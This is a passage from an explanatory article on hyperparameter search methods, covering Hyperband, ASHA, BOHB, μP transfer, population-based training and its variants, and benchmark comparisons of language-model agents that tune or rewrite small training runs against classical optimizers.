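| 9 | 9 | 2 | 243 |
| 6 | 27 | 1 | 324 |
| 5 | 81 | 0 | 405 |

The bottom row is ordinary random search. The five brackets together test 128 configurations with the compute of 21 full runs. Running all five takes about four times the compute of the top bracket alone, but it protects the search against dropping configurations too early.

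Li and colleagues tested the brackets separately by tuning four hyperparameters of LeNet, a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. Over about 70 repeats, the bracket that started with 27 configurations did best, ahead of both the most and the least aggressive brackets. Hyperband did nearly as well without any advance information about which bracket to favor.

Hedging across brackets was less useful on a larger network with eight hyperparameters, tuned on three image datasets. Hyperband was more than 20 times as fast as random search, and its first answer, after compute worth five full runs, was often as good as other methods' answers after 50. But repeating only the most aggressive bracket beat every other method on two of the datasets and nearly tied for first on the third, which contains photographs of house numbers. The version of SMAC with early stopping also beat Hyperband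 on that third dataset.

On the same three datasets, SMAC, TPE and Spearmint trained every model in full and did not consistently beat random search with double the budget. Allocating compute adaptively therefore saved far more of it here than selecting configurations adaptively did.

### Promotion without waiting

Successive halving is hard to run efficiently on many machines. A rung is the group of configurations trained for the same amount, and all of them must finish that training before the search can choose the survivors, so a slow trial delays the rest, as in any synchronized round. The higher rungs also have too few configurations to keep many machines busy.

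Li, Jamieson and colleagues (2020), in *A System for Massively Parallel Hyperparameter Tuning*, removed the waiting with the Asynchronous Successive Halving Algorithm, or ASHA.

Whenever a machine becomes free, ASHA checks each rung, starting near the top, for a configuration in the best third of results so far that has not yet moved up. If there is one, the machine trains it to the next rung. If not, the machine starts a new random configuration at the bottom. The best of the first three configurations to finish a rung therefore moves up at once, even if dozens of others are still training. The fraction can also be a quarter or a half.

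Some of these promotions are mistakes, because a configuration that leads a small group may be mediocre in a larger one. Li and colleagues estimate that ASHA wrongly promotes about √n of the first n configurations on the bottom rung. The proportion of mistakes shrinks as 1/√n, for the same reason that the error in an opinion poll shrinks as more people are polled. That would mean roughly 10 mistakes among 100 configurations (10%) and 100 among 10,000 (1%).

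A wrong promotion wastes some training but doesn't take a place from a better configuration, because the rung keeps growing and any configuration in its best third can still move up later. In tests on one machine, ASHA did about as well as ordinary successive halving.

ASHA can also deliver a fully trained model quickly. Suppose a full run takes nine units of time, weaker configurations are dropped after one and three units, and the laboratory has nine machines. Each machine trains one configuration for one unit, three of those configurations go on to three units, and one continues to nine. If each stage starts from scratch, the first fully trained model takes 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 units, or 1.44 times as long as one full run. If each stage resumes from saved progress, the model takes nine units, the same as one full run. If each machine instead ran its own successive halving from scratch, the first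 fully trained model would take three times as long as one full run.

Li and colleagues also simulated 25 machines with random delays and crashes. When training times varied a lot, ASHA trained many more configurations to completion than the synchronous version and finished its first one much sooner. Even rare crashes can delay the synchronous version, because it has to deal with each stopped run before it can move on. A 0.1% chance of a crash in each unit of training would stop about 23% of runs that last 256 units.

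### Tests with 25 and 500 machines

Li and colleagues compared ASHA on one machine and on 25 machines, using two tuning tasks for networks that classify small photographs. One task kept the network's structure fixed, while the other tuned ten hyperparameters, including the number of layers and filters.

| Task | Target test error | 1 machine | 25 machines | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed structure | below 21% | nearly 400 minutes | about 40 minutes | about 10 times |
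| Structure also tuned | below 23% | about 700 minutes | under 25 minutes | at least 28 times |

On the fixed-structure task, 25 machines gave only a tenfold speedup. Li and colleagues explain that the task was fairly easy, since a few hundred configurations were enough to find a good one, and ASHA tested over 1,000 in 40 minutes. The length of a training run also limited the speedup. With 400 minutes of work divided evenly, 25 machines would finish in 16 minutes, but training a single model took about 40.

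The speedup on the other task is slightly more than 25 machines should normally provide. This is likely due to chance, because the times are averages over only five searches with 25 machines and ten with one. Training times on this task averaged 30 minutes with a standard deviation of 27, so waiting for slow trials wasted an especially large amount of time, and ASHA did much better than synchronous successive halving.

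The largest test used 500 machines to tune a language model with nine hyperparameters. Li and colleagues measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely candidates the model has for the next word. ASHA found good configurations in about the time one full training run takes on average. It reached a perplexity below 80 about three times as fast as Vizier, Google's internal tuning service. Its best model scored 76.6, compared with 78.4 for a published model of the same kind that was as large as the search allowed.

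In the comparison with ASHA, Vizier ran without its early-stopping rule because its developers had warned of a bug in the code. Li and colleagues put the speedup from Vizier's early-stopping rules at about three times. ASHA's lead was no larger than that, so Vizier might have matched ASHA with a working version of the rule.

Some configurations also had perplexities far above the average, which distorted the statistical model that Vizier used to choose new trials. Li and colleagues capped perplexity at 1,000, but the problem remained. ASHA was unaffected because it uses only the order of the scores. That is an advantage, but a Bayesian method that transforms extreme scores, as HEBO does, might have been less affected than Vizier.

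With 500 machines and no early stopping, a search also has few results to learn from during the first training run. Vizier therefore had to choose most of its first 500 configurations with almost no information, while ASHA was already comparing partly trained models and moving machines to the better ones.

### Adding adaptive selection

ASHA and Hyperband draw their configurations at random, so earlier results don't affect which new ones they try. *BOHB* (Falkner, Klein and Hutter, 2018) added adaptive selection to Hyperband. It keeps the brackets and the cuts, but chooses most new configurations with a version of TPE that considers all the hyperparameters together. It uses results from the longest training length that has enough of them, so it relies less on short runs as the search continues. It still draws a fixed share of configurations at random, in case the short runs are misleading.

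On problems with six neural-network hyperparameters, Hyperband was at first about three times as fast as random search, but random search had nearly caught up by the end. BOHB reached Hyperband's final result 100 times as fast as Hyperband did. Falkner and colleagues ran these searches on statistical models fitted to earlier training results, so they could repeat each search many times. Such models may be smoother than real training, which would favour adaptive selection.

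The factor of 100 applies late in a long search, when random draws seldom improve on the best configuration so far. HEBO's large multiple in the 2020 contest arose the same way. Of the two kinds of adaptation, early stopping seems to help most at the start of a search and selection near the optimum.

BOHB did less well when Li and colleagues compared it with ASHA. With one machine, it had no clear advantage over successive halving with randomly drawn configurations. With 25 machines, it found a slightly better final configuration than ASHA on the fixed-structure task, but ASHA found a good one 1.5 times as fast.

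On the task that also tuned the network's structure, BOHB did worse than even synchronous successive halving, which also waits for slow trials. BOHB tended to select configurations that took longer to train, so it completed fewer. In a separate search over network designs with 16 machines, the average final error was 3.24% for ASHA, 3.36% for BOHB and 3.42% for synchronous successive halving. These averages suggest a small benefit from adaptive selection and a larger one from not waiting for slow trials, though each covers only four searches.

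Adding workers speeds up BOHB, but with diminishing returns. In one test by Falkner and colleagues, a single worker took about 2,000 seconds to come within a set distance of the optimum, while 32 workers took about 130 seconds, which is about 15 times as fast. With two or four workers, the speedup was nearly proportional to the number of workers.

BOHB also tuned an image classifier using 19 workers. The whole search used less compute than three full training runs per worker, and the resulting model had a test error of 2.78%. However, on an artificial problem with 64 dimensions, TPE and SMAC overtook BOHB because its short, noisy evaluations predicted the results of full ones poorly.

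### Tuning large models with small ones

Developers can typically train a frontier model only once at its largest size, according to *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026), so even a few full-sized trials may be too many. By 2026, Jamieson had heard that developers train several small models, enlarge the best ones, and train those for longer on more data, then repeat the process with the best of the enlarged models. This is a form of adaptive allocation across model sizes. Jamieson and Talwalkar don't claim that Hyperband inspired the practice, since it developed separately among people who build language models.

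A larger model usually can't resume a smaller one's training, so each stage starts training from scratch. The earlier stages can still add little time. If every stage uses the same machines and ten times the compute of the stage before, all the earlier stages together add about 11% to the time of the last one.

The approach uses small models to predict which settings will work in large ones. The learning rate is again a difficulty, because its best value normally changes with the network's width, which is the number of units in a layer. Each unit adds up weighted inputs from every unit in the previous layer, so if the initial random weights had the same spread at every width, a layer 100 times as wide would produce sums about ten times as large. *Optimal Embedding Learning Rate in LLMs* (2025) gives the usual correction, which is to make the variance of the weights in hidden layers inversely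 proportional to the width.

Maximal update parametrization, or μP, which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2021, combines this correction with rules for scaling the learning rate. It aims to make training behave similarly at every width, so that the best learning rate for a small model also suits a large one. Using μP to transfer settings from small models to large ones is called μTransfer. *Towards Guided Descent* (2025) reports that in the original experiments, settings tuned on a model with 40 million parameters were used for one with 6.7 billion. The tuning took 7% of the compute needed to train the large model.

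Recent tests support transferring the best learning rate across model widths but show limits when training length changes. In *Block-Based Double Decoders* (2026), the best learning rate for models with half a million parameters was also best for the larger ones tested. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* found that the best learning rate carried over to wider models but was lower for longer training runs, which is a serious limit for developers who tune with short runs.

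Tuned settings can also fail to transfer to deeper networks. In *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026), settings tuned on a small image model worked in wider networks but not in a much deeper one, which learned poorly, probably because the training steps were too large. However, the theory behind μP covers only width, and the test also moved the settings to a new dataset, where the original method doesn't guarantee transfer. The paper also proposes a method that competes with μP.

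Researchers also disagree about why μTransfer works. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, found that μP's assumptions hold only briefly at the start of training, and that afterward weight decay, which steadily shrinks the model's weights, keeps training similar across widths. They argue that μP acts mainly as a warmup, an initial period of low learning rates, and that a modified warmup schedule could largely replace it. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) also cites research in which μTransfer helped mostly early in training and needed weight decay adjusted to keep working.

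*Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) proposes ways to measure how well settings transfer, so that developers can compare methods. It also finds that training becomes unstable if the learning rate is too low in the embedding layer, which turns words or word fragments into numbers.

Where hyperparameters transfer from small models to large ones, a laboratory can run many short rounds of experiments on the small models and skip the search at full size. It still needs a rule, or a compute-heavy test, for any hyperparameter whose best value changes with depth or training length.

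### Adapting inside the training run

In the bracket of 81 configurations, all four cuts happen in the first third of the winner's training. Because the search adapts during training, ASHA can make hundreds of promotions in the time one training run takes.

Once the search has dropped most configurations, a laboratory can use the free machines to train the rest faster. In the ASHA paper, Li and colleagues estimated how much this could speed up training for Inception, an image classifier that would take 24 days to train on one of the graphics processors they considered. At most 16 processors could share the work while each stayed at least 75% as efficient as one working alone, and at that efficiency training would take two days. Each added processor saves less time than the one before, because training steps must run in sequence and the processors must exchange results at every step.

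## Population-based training

Every model in an ASHA search keeps the hyperparameters it started with, although a learning rate that works well early in training is often too high later on. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, introduced a method that changes the hyperparameters while the models train. Population-based training, or PBT, begins like random search, with a group of models that train at the same time from different configurations and different random weights. At regular intervals, each model goes through these steps:

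1. The program scores the partly trained model.
2. If the score is in the bottom 20%, the model copies the weights and hyperparameters of a random model from the top 20%.
3. The program multiplies each copied hyperparameter by 0.8 or 1.2, chosen at random, so that the copy doesn't simply repeat the original.
4. Training continues from the copied weights.

The other models carry on unchanged. No model has to wait for the rest, because each can read the latest scores and saved weights from shared storage. Some versions copy only if a statistical test shows a real difference in scores, and some occasionally redraw a hyperparameter from its original range.

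### An example with four models

Suppose four models tune only the learning rate, and the weakest copies the strongest after each third of training. The accuracies are invented.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate, first third | 0.100 | 0.050 | 0.020 | 0.005 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 55% | 48% | 30% |
| Learning rate, second third | 0.100 | 0.050 | 0.020 | 0.080 (copied from model 1) |
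| Accuracy | 66% | 68% | 63% | 70% |
| Learning rate, last third | 0.100 | 0.050 | 0.064 (copied from model 4) | 0.080 |
| Final accuracy | 69% | 73% | 76% | 74% |

Model 3 wins, but its weights were trained in three models. They were trained in model 1 for the first third of the run at a learning rate of 0.100, in model 4 for the second third at 0.080, and in model 3 for the last third at 0.064. The search therefore produced a schedule of falling learning rates, which none of the four starting configurations contained. The second copying step depended on the first, since model 4 would not have been in the lead without the weights from model 1.

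The search takes as long as one training run and uses the compute of four. The copying discards a third of a run from model 4 and two thirds from model 3. It also leaves unknown how well a learning rate of 0.020 would have done by the end.

### The original experiments

Jaderberg and colleagues at DeepMind tested PBT on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, here in games), translation and image generation. In the games, they compared PBT with random search using the same number of models and training steps.

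| Task | Models | Baseline | Baseline result | PBT result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Lab, 15 levels of a 3D game | 40 | Random search | 93% of human score | 106% |
| Atari, 4 games | 80 | Random search | 147% of human score | 181% |
| StarCraft II, 6 small games | 30 | Random search | 36% of human score | 39% |
| English to German translation | 32 | Heavily tuned settings | 22.30 BLEU | 22.65 BLEU |
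| Image generation | 45 | Best of several hand-designed schedules | Inception score 6.45 | 6.89 |

BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a human one, and the Inception score uses an image classifier to rate generated pictures. The gain in translation was small, but the baseline had already been tuned extensively by hand and with Bayesian optimization. PBT also found a similar learning-rate schedule without being given it. The rate started low, jumped a thousandfold and then gradually declined. PBT's schedule for dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, was one a person would be unlikely to try. The dropout rate rose almost tenfold, fell back to its starting value and then slowly climbed again.

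The Atari experiments also varied the number of models, which allows a rough comparison with larger random searches. The table shows average game scores over three repeats.

| Game | Random search, 10 models | PBT, 10 | PBT, 40 | Random search, 80 | PBT, 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar | 1,742 | 1,511 | 2,752 | 2,055 | 3,018 |
| Gravitar | 3,970 | 4,110 | 4,481 | 4,279 | 5,386 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 5,635 | 5,509 | 8,124 | 6,506 | 9,001 |
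| Enduro | 1,838 | 1,958 | 2,228 | 2,166 | 2,292 |

With 10 models, PBT was no better than random search overall. With 40, it beat random search with 80 runs on every game, though its leads on Gravitar and Enduro were small compared with the variation between repeats. Random search would therefore probably need more than 80 runs to match PBT with 40 models, but the experiment doesn't show how many more. Jaderberg and colleagues found that 20 to 40 models were enough for consistent gains, with diminishing returns beyond that.

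### Copying weights and changing settings

PBT could help by finding better hyperparameters or by spreading the weights of models that happened to learn well. Jaderberg and colleagues separated these two effects on four DeepMind Lab levels, using 20 models. Each level's scores are on a different scale.

| Level | Random search | PBT on hyperparameters only | PBT on weights only | Full PBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
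| Non-match | 42.6 | 14.5 | 56.0 | 53.2 |
| Watermaze | 27.9 | 33.2 | 34.6 | 36.8 |
| Horseshoe | 77.4 | 44.2 | 56.3 | 87.5 |
| Random-goal maze | 82.2 | 81.5 | 74.2 | 96.1 |

Full PBT beat random search on all four levels. Copying weights alone helped on two levels and hurt on two, and changing only the hyperparameters helped on one. The gain therefore seems to come from combining the two, although four levels are few and the results vary widely. In another test, full PBT did better than training with its final hyperparameters, which suggests that the schedule mattered as well as the final values.

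In a toy problem, copying between two workers achieves a higher score than either can reach alone. The score is 1.2 minus the squares of two numbers, which both start at 0.9. One worker's settings let it reduce only the first number, and the other's only the second, so each worker alone gets stuck at about 0.4. If the weaker worker copies the stronger one's progress every four steps and then slightly changes its own settings, the pair reaches the maximum of 1.2. Most of the improvement comes from the copying.

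### Comparison with ASHA

Li and colleagues included PBT in their tests of ASHA, with populations of 25 models and 30 rounds of copying per run. On a single machine, successive halving, ASHA and related methods were about three times as fast as PBT at tuning an image classifier with a fixed structure. When the task also included tuning the structure, PBT did about as well as successive halving and ASHA. With 25 machines, ASHA again beat PBT on the first task and roughly tied with it on the second.

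One likely reason is the number of configurations each method could try. Successive halving started with 256 configurations and used about as much compute as five full training runs, while one PBT population started with only 25 and used 25 full runs. A single machine also has to train the 25 models in turn, so PBT loses its main advantage of finishing in the time of one run.

In a third test, Li and colleagues tuned a language model on 16 GPUs. PBT led at first, but ASHA caught up, and even its worst search ended with a better configuration than PBT's best.

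The developers of ASHA ran these tests, and PBT has done better in tests run by researchers who work on PBT. *Multi-Objective Population Based Training*, by Dushatskiy, Chebykin and colleagues, adapts PBT to problems with two or more goals, such as accuracy and fairness. The adapted version beat random search and a version of ASHA designed for such problems.

PBT also has trouble with hyperparameters that change a network's structure, because the copied weights have to fit the new network. A layer with 3 × 3 filters has 9,216 weights if it connects 32 channels to 32 others, and 36,864 if it connects 64 to 64. If PBT copied the smaller network and then doubled its width, three quarters of the layer's weights would have no values to copy. Changing the number of layers causes a similar problem.

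Li and colleagues got around this by letting PBT copy a network's structure but never alter it, so each population could choose only among the 25 structures it started with. They left PBT out of their main search over network designs. A later variant, BG-PBT, instead trains the new network to imitate the old one, a technique called distillation. This works across different structures, but developers have to adapt the procedure to each kind of task.

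### Choices that help early and hurt later

PBT is greedy, meaning it keeps the models that score best at the next comparison. Lowering the learning rate often improves a model's score right away, because the model settles into the nearest good solution. In *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training*, Dalibard and Jaderberg (2021) point out that good hand-tuned schedules often keep the learning rate high for much of training. PBT may replace models that keep a high learning rate before they can benefit from it.

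In *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training*, Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues (2025) measured the loss in performance on five simulated robots that learn to move. They trained 32 models at once and ran PBT's copying step every million training steps. The random search also used 32 models, but without copying. The table shows typical rewards over seven repeats.

| Robot | Random search, 50 million steps | PBT, 50 million | Random search, 1 billion | PBT, 1 billion |
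|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 9,021 | 8,348 | 17,713 | 16,171 |
| Hopper | 2,437 | 2,542 | 2,498 | 2,519 |
| Ant | 6,858 | 6,820 | 9,050 | 7,900 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,906 | 4,914 | 5,503 | 5,143 |
| Walker2D | 3,309 | 3,822 | 7,005 | 3,870 |

After 50 million steps, PBT was ahead of random search on three of the five robots. After a billion steps it was behind on four, even though it had about a thousand chances to adjust its hyperparameters and random search had none. On Walker2D, PBT hardly improved during the last 950 million steps, while random search doubled its reward.

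Doulazmi and colleagues describe two ways this happens. In hyperparameter collapse, models with low learning rates win the early comparisons, their copies get even lower rates, and soon no model explores enough to find a better solution. In diversity collapse, repeated copying makes the models nearly alike. To isolate diversity collapse, they gave all 32 models the same fixed hyperparameters and copied only weights. Copying still did worse than independent training on some robots. It did better on HalfCheetah and Walker2D, where letting PBT also change the hyperparameters made its results worse.

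### Newer variants

Parker-Holder and colleagues introduced Population Based Bandits (PB2) in 2020. It replaces PBT's random changes with Bayesian optimization. PB2 fits a Gaussian process to predict how much a model's score will improve over an interval, given its hyperparameters and the stage of training, and uses these predictions to choose the next settings. It is meant for small populations, where random changes explore too little.

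Better predictions of the next improvement don't remove the greediness. In the robot experiments, PB2 usually matched or beat PBT but also fell behind random search in the long run, though the population of 32 models was larger than PB2 is designed for. Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman (2025) also showed in *To be greedy, or not to be* that the theoretical guarantees for such methods are only that their results approach those of the greedy schedule. Earlier papers had claimed that the results would approach those of the best possible schedule.

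Other variants are designed to evaluate models over longer periods. Dalibard and Jaderberg divided the population into groups and, in some of them, selected models by their rate of improvement instead of their current score. Doulazmi and colleagues used four groups of eight models, which copy every 1, 10, 25 and 50 million steps respectively. A fast group can copy both weights and hyperparameters from a better model in a slower group. Slower groups can copy only weights from faster ones, so that hyperparameters that favor short-term gains don't spread to them. This method beat both PBT and random search on all five robots after a billion steps. On Walker2D, its reward was 9,545, compared with 7,005 for random search.

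The best interval between hyperparameter updates varies by task, and trying several uses more compute. *Iterated Population Based Training with Task-Agnostic Restarts* (Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman, 2025) introduces IPBT, which adjusts the interval during the search. IPBT starts with an interval of 1% of the training run. When progress stalls, it restarts with an interval twice as long. Half of the models keep their old weights, shrunk and with some noise added, and the other half get new random weights. The total amount of training stays the same.

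They tested IPBT with eight models on four image-classification tasks and four robot tasks. It did significantly better than random search, ASHA and SMAC3, a newer version of SMAC that also stops weak runs early. Those methods can't change settings during training, so for the comparison they could choose from a family of learning-rate schedules. IPBT also beat four of the five older PBT variants, even when each variant used the best of four intervals for each task. The fifth, BG-PBT, scored higher than IPBT when it used its best interval, but the difference was not statistically significant, and finding that interval took four times the compute.

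### Why independent runs don't reproduce it

In the translation experiment, training lasted 400,000 steps and each model could copy another every 2,000 steps, so the final model could depend on a chain of up to about 200 decisions. The search still took no longer than one training run, because training continued from partly trained weights after each decision. *A Generalized Framework For Population Based Training* (Li, Spyra and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that explicitly treats PBT as many short trials that start from the saved weights of earlier ones.

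A laboratory could try to replace these decisions with independent runs that each follow a different schedule. If the learning rate can rise, fall or stay the same at each of 30 points, there are about 200 trillion schedules for every starting value, though many are nearly equivalent and a few simple shapes may be good enough. Independent runs also can't copy the weights of a model that got lucky in another run.

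Suppose training has five stages, and in each stage one model in four learns especially well by chance. Only one independent run in 1,024 would be lucky in all five stages, so a laboratory would need 3,067 runs for a 95% chance of getting one. If 16 models train together and all of them copy a lucky one after each stage, the chance is also 95%. With independent runs, the laboratory would need about 190 times as many machines to have the same chance in the same time.

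This calculation assumes that a model's lead at the end of a stage lasts. On Walker2D it evidently didn't, and independent runs did much better than PBT. Waiting longer between comparisons makes them more reliable but allows fewer of them. A search can make 99 successive rounds of copying decisions before training ends if the interval is 1% of the run, but only two if it is a third.

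## Language-model agents tuning a small model

The searches described so far all choose from options that a person has fixed. In Karpathy's *autoresearch* (2026), a language-model agent rewrites the training code itself. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees, released the program in March 2026. It trains a language model with about 50 million parameters on a single GPU. One file prepares the data and scores the results, and the agent may not change it. Another contains the model, the optimizer and the training loop, and the agent may change anything there. A text file holds a person's instructions to the agent, which repeats these steps:

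1. It edits the training file.
2. It trains the model from scratch for five minutes.
3. It checks the score on text held back from training.
4. It keeps the edit if the score improved, and otherwise goes back to the previous version.

The score is in bits per byte, the average number of bits it takes to encode each byte of text using the model's predictions. A lower score is better. Because every run lasts five minutes, a larger model has to make up for completing fewer training steps. The time limit also means that the same code scores better on a faster GPU, so people can't compare results across machines.

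An agent completes about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 overnight. It sees every earlier result before choosing the next edit, so the serial depth can be as high as the number of experiments. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in Karpathy's two-day run, the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, which together sped up the training of a larger model by 11%. There were an average of 34 rejected edits for each improvement. The agent could have tried those edits in parallel if it had thought of them in advance, but the run doesn't show how much it learned from each failure.

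Karpathy expects the next step to be many agents experimenting in parallel. Some critics told him he had rediscovered AutoML, the field of automated model tuning and design. He replied that older searches for network designs were useless compared with an agent that writes arbitrary code and learns from its experiments.

### Agents against classical methods

*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (2026) compared the two approaches on Karpathy's task. Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues automatically extracted 14 hyperparameters from the training file, including the network's depth, two batch sizes and four learning rates, and set the ranges by hand. Each method had 24 hours of training time on one GPU, in five-minute trials. The time that language models spent choosing trials did not count toward this limit. They ran every search with three random seeds.

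The classical methods were random search, TPE, SMAC and CMA-ES. CMA-ES draws configurations from a bell-shaped distribution, then moves and reshapes it towards those that scored well. One language-model agent chose values for the 14 hyperparameters, and another edited the code freely, as in Karpathy's setup. Ferreira and colleagues also tested two versions of LLAMBO, a form of Bayesian optimization that uses a language model as the surrogate, and introduced Centaur, which combines CMA-ES with a language model.

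| Method | Language model | Best bits per byte (mean of 3 searches) | Standard deviation | Trials that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 | 0.0012 | 17% |
| Centaur | Qwen3.5 27B | 0.9763 | 0.0005 | 15% |
| TPE | None | 0.9768 | 0.0019 | 11% |
| Agent editing code | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9770 | 0.0027 | 5% |
| SMAC | None | 0.9778 | 0.0020 | 36% |
| CMA-ES | None | 0.9785 | 0.0036 | 16% |
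| Agent editing code | Qwen3.5 27B | 0.9814 | 0.0046 | 12% |
| LLAMBO, as first published | Qwen3.5 27B | 0.9862 | 0.0041 | 48% |
| Random search | None | 0.9873 | 0.0021 | 56% |
| LLAMBO, software-library version | Qwen3.5 27B | 0.9882 | 0.0012 | 61% |
| Agent choosing 14 values | Qwen3.5 27B | 0.9904 | 0.0002 | 1% |

Every search began from Karpathy's default settings, which score about 0.991. Within the fixed search space, TPE, SMAC and CMA-ES clearly beat the methods that relied on a language model alone. The agent that chose the 14 values barely improved on the defaults and did worse than random search.

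Letting the agent edit code narrowed its gap with the classical methods. With Qwen3.5, an open model, the code-editing agent reached 0.9814, but the classical methods found an equally good configuration about four times as fast. With Opus 4.6, the agent came within 0.0002 of TPE, a difference about a tenth the size of the variation between seeds. Three searches per method are too few to distinguish results that close, though Ferreira and colleagues describe the agent as still falling short of TPE.

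TPE also improved on the defaults by nearly four times as much as random search did. This suggests a large benefit from adaptive selection, but the study never gave random search a bigger budget, so it doesn't show how many random trials would match TPE.

### Losing track of earlier trials

Ferreira and colleagues' explanation is that language models struggle to keep track of what earlier trials have shown. Both versions of LLAMBO ran out of memory about as often as random search, even though their prompts listed past trials. TPE and CMA-ES, which store what they have learned as explicit numbers, soon avoided configurations too large for the GPU.

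The 61% failure rate of LLAMBO's library version is weak evidence about memory for past results, because that version hides failed trials from the model that predicts scores. Failures also don't explain the whole ranking. SMAC ran out of memory in 36% of its trials and still did slightly better than CMA-ES, while the agent that chose 14 values almost never ran out of memory and finished last. That agent did poorly because it explored too little. Its average change from one trial to the next was about a seventh the size of TPE's, and it stayed close to its starting point all day.

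The diagnosis also applies mainly to the smaller models. Ferreira and colleagues turned off Qwen3.5's extended reasoning, and code-editing agents based on Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro ran out of memory in only 3–5% of trials.

In Centaur, CMA-ES keeps track of the search. On 30% of trials, the language model is given the configuration that CMA-ES proposes, the current center, width and shape of its distribution, the five best configurations and the last 20 trials. The language model can replace the proposal with its own configuration, and nearly always does. CMA-ES updates its distribution after every trial, including those where the language model chose the configuration.

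In one case, CMA-ES had proposed full-text attention in every layer of the network. The language model switched all the layers to short-range attention, which saves memory, and rounded the batch sizes to powers of two, which suit GPU hardware. The trial set a new best score for that search. CMA-ES has no built-in information about transformers, so it could have found such rules only by trial and error.

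When Qwen3.5 27B chose 80% of the trials instead of 30%, the score worsened to 0.9902, far behind CMA-ES alone, though this test used only two seeds per setting. A model with 0.8 billion parameters did about as well in Centaur as the 27-billion version. Centaur with either model was nearly level with TPE, and only the version with Opus 4.6 beat TPE by more than a small margin.

### What a fixed search space leaves out

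TPE did much worse in a later test with newer models and broader goals. In *Auto-Research Arena*, Chen, Ge and colleagues (2026) used Karpathy's task, but the goal was to reduce nine measures, such as model size, training time and memory, while keeping the score below 1.05 bits per byte. Each search was limited to 100 experiments. TPE ranked last of seven methods, behind six that used Claude Opus 5.

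When the goal was the smallest model, TPE cut the parameters from 50.3 million to 26.4 million, and the agents cut them to between 13.2 and 17.8 million. One of the agents' ideas was to use the same layer several times instead of storing separate ones. TPE couldn't try this because it could only adjust a predefined list of hyperparameters.

Agents that are free to edit code often leave the learning procedure unchanged. In *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026), agents had four hours to improve the training algorithms of ten research projects. Of the 263 submissions that changed anything, 141 adjusted only things like hyperparameters, checkpoints and model capacity. The other 122 changed the learning procedure and scored higher on average, 0.226 against 0.126 on a scale where the original algorithm scores 0.1 and a perfect result scores 1.

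### Ten thousand experiments on one task

Xiaoyi Li (2026) argues in *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* that agents do search for better architectures. Two agents, one using Claude Opus and the other Gemini 2.5 Pro, ran 10,469 experiments on recognizing collisions in dashcam videos, over 27 days with up to 16 GPUs. They could combine six backbones (pretrained networks that turn each frame into numbers), five encoders (which relate the frames over time) and various training settings.

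Li used analysis of variance to separate the effect of architecture from that of tuning. The analysis grouped 838 experiments by backbone and encoder, then compared the differences between the groups' average scores with the variation inside each group. Differences between groups accounted for 94% of the variation in scores, leaving 6% for hyperparameters and everything else.

However, the groups were very uneven in size, and the figure fell to 50% when Li took ten experiments from each. It also depends on what the agents tried, since running many experiments with a poor backbone increases the share due to architecture. Among experiments with the best backbone, the encoder explained only 3.5% of the variation. Most of the effect therefore came from choosing one of six backbones on a list, which any hyperparameter search could include as a categorical option. The agents did go beyond the list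 by combining three backbones, and the best of those models ranked tenth.

Li also compared the agents with random search and TPE. The table shows the best average precision found so far, where 1 is perfect.

| Search | After 50 experiments | After 100 | After 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents, in the order they worked | 0.985 | 0.985 | 0.990 |
| The agents' experiments, in random order | 0.988 | 0.990 | 0.994 |
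| The agents' experiments, in an order chosen by TPE | 0.987 | 0.991 | 0.995 |
| New random configurations | 0.965 | 0.975 | – |

The middle rows replay configurations that the agents had already designed, so they can't show whether random search or TPE would have found those configurations. They also don't show that the agents worked in a bad order. If a search improves by using earlier results, its best results come late, and shuffling moves some of them toward the start.

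The new random configurations are a fairer baseline, but Li ran only 172 of them and never ran TPE from scratch. The comparison also favors the agents because Li counts their experiments only from the last major bug fix. By then they had completed about 7,500 others and had largely settled on the best backbone, so their lead after "50 experiments" reflects a great deal of earlier learning.

Bugs affected about 8,975 experiments. One caused the program to score models on contaminated data, and others made it silently ignore the chosen loss function and method of combining frames. The agents didn't catch these errors, so a person had to find and fix them. Li's main result is an average precision of 0.9245, so the scores above 0.98 in the table can't be on the same scale. In a check on a second set of collision videos, architecture again mattered most, though a different backbone led and the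 check used only 31 experiments.

The campaign also had far fewer sequential steps than experiments. The agents went through 819 and 864 cycles of reading results and proposing new experiments, so the chain of decisions by any one agent was at most 864 steps long, less than a tenth of the number of experiments. In each cycle, an agent proposed three to five configurations, and an automatic program expanded the promising ones into small sweeps.

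### Sixteen GPUs instead of one

SkyPilot, which develops software for running jobs on cloud computers, gave one Claude Code agent 16 GPUs for Karpathy's task. In eight hours, the agent submitted about 910 experiments, of which about 700 gave valid results. The best score improved from 1.003 to 0.974 bits per byte. This was a single run, so it is unclear how much luck was involved, and SkyPilot has a commercial interest in promoting parallel experiments.

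SkyPilot says the agent reached its result in 8 hours, compared with 72 hours on one GPU, a ninefold speedup. The 72 hours is an estimate, because SkyPilot calls the sequential baseline "simulated". It roughly matches the time one GPU would take to run the same 700 valid experiments at 10 an hour. The run therefore measured how much faster the experiments finished, at about 90 an hour instead of 10. It did not test whether an agent that saw each result before choosing the next experiment would have needed fewer experiments.

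Even on that assumption, the parallel search used 1.8 times as much compute: 128 GPU-hours (sixteen GPUs for eight hours), compared with an estimated 72 GPU-hours for the sequential search.

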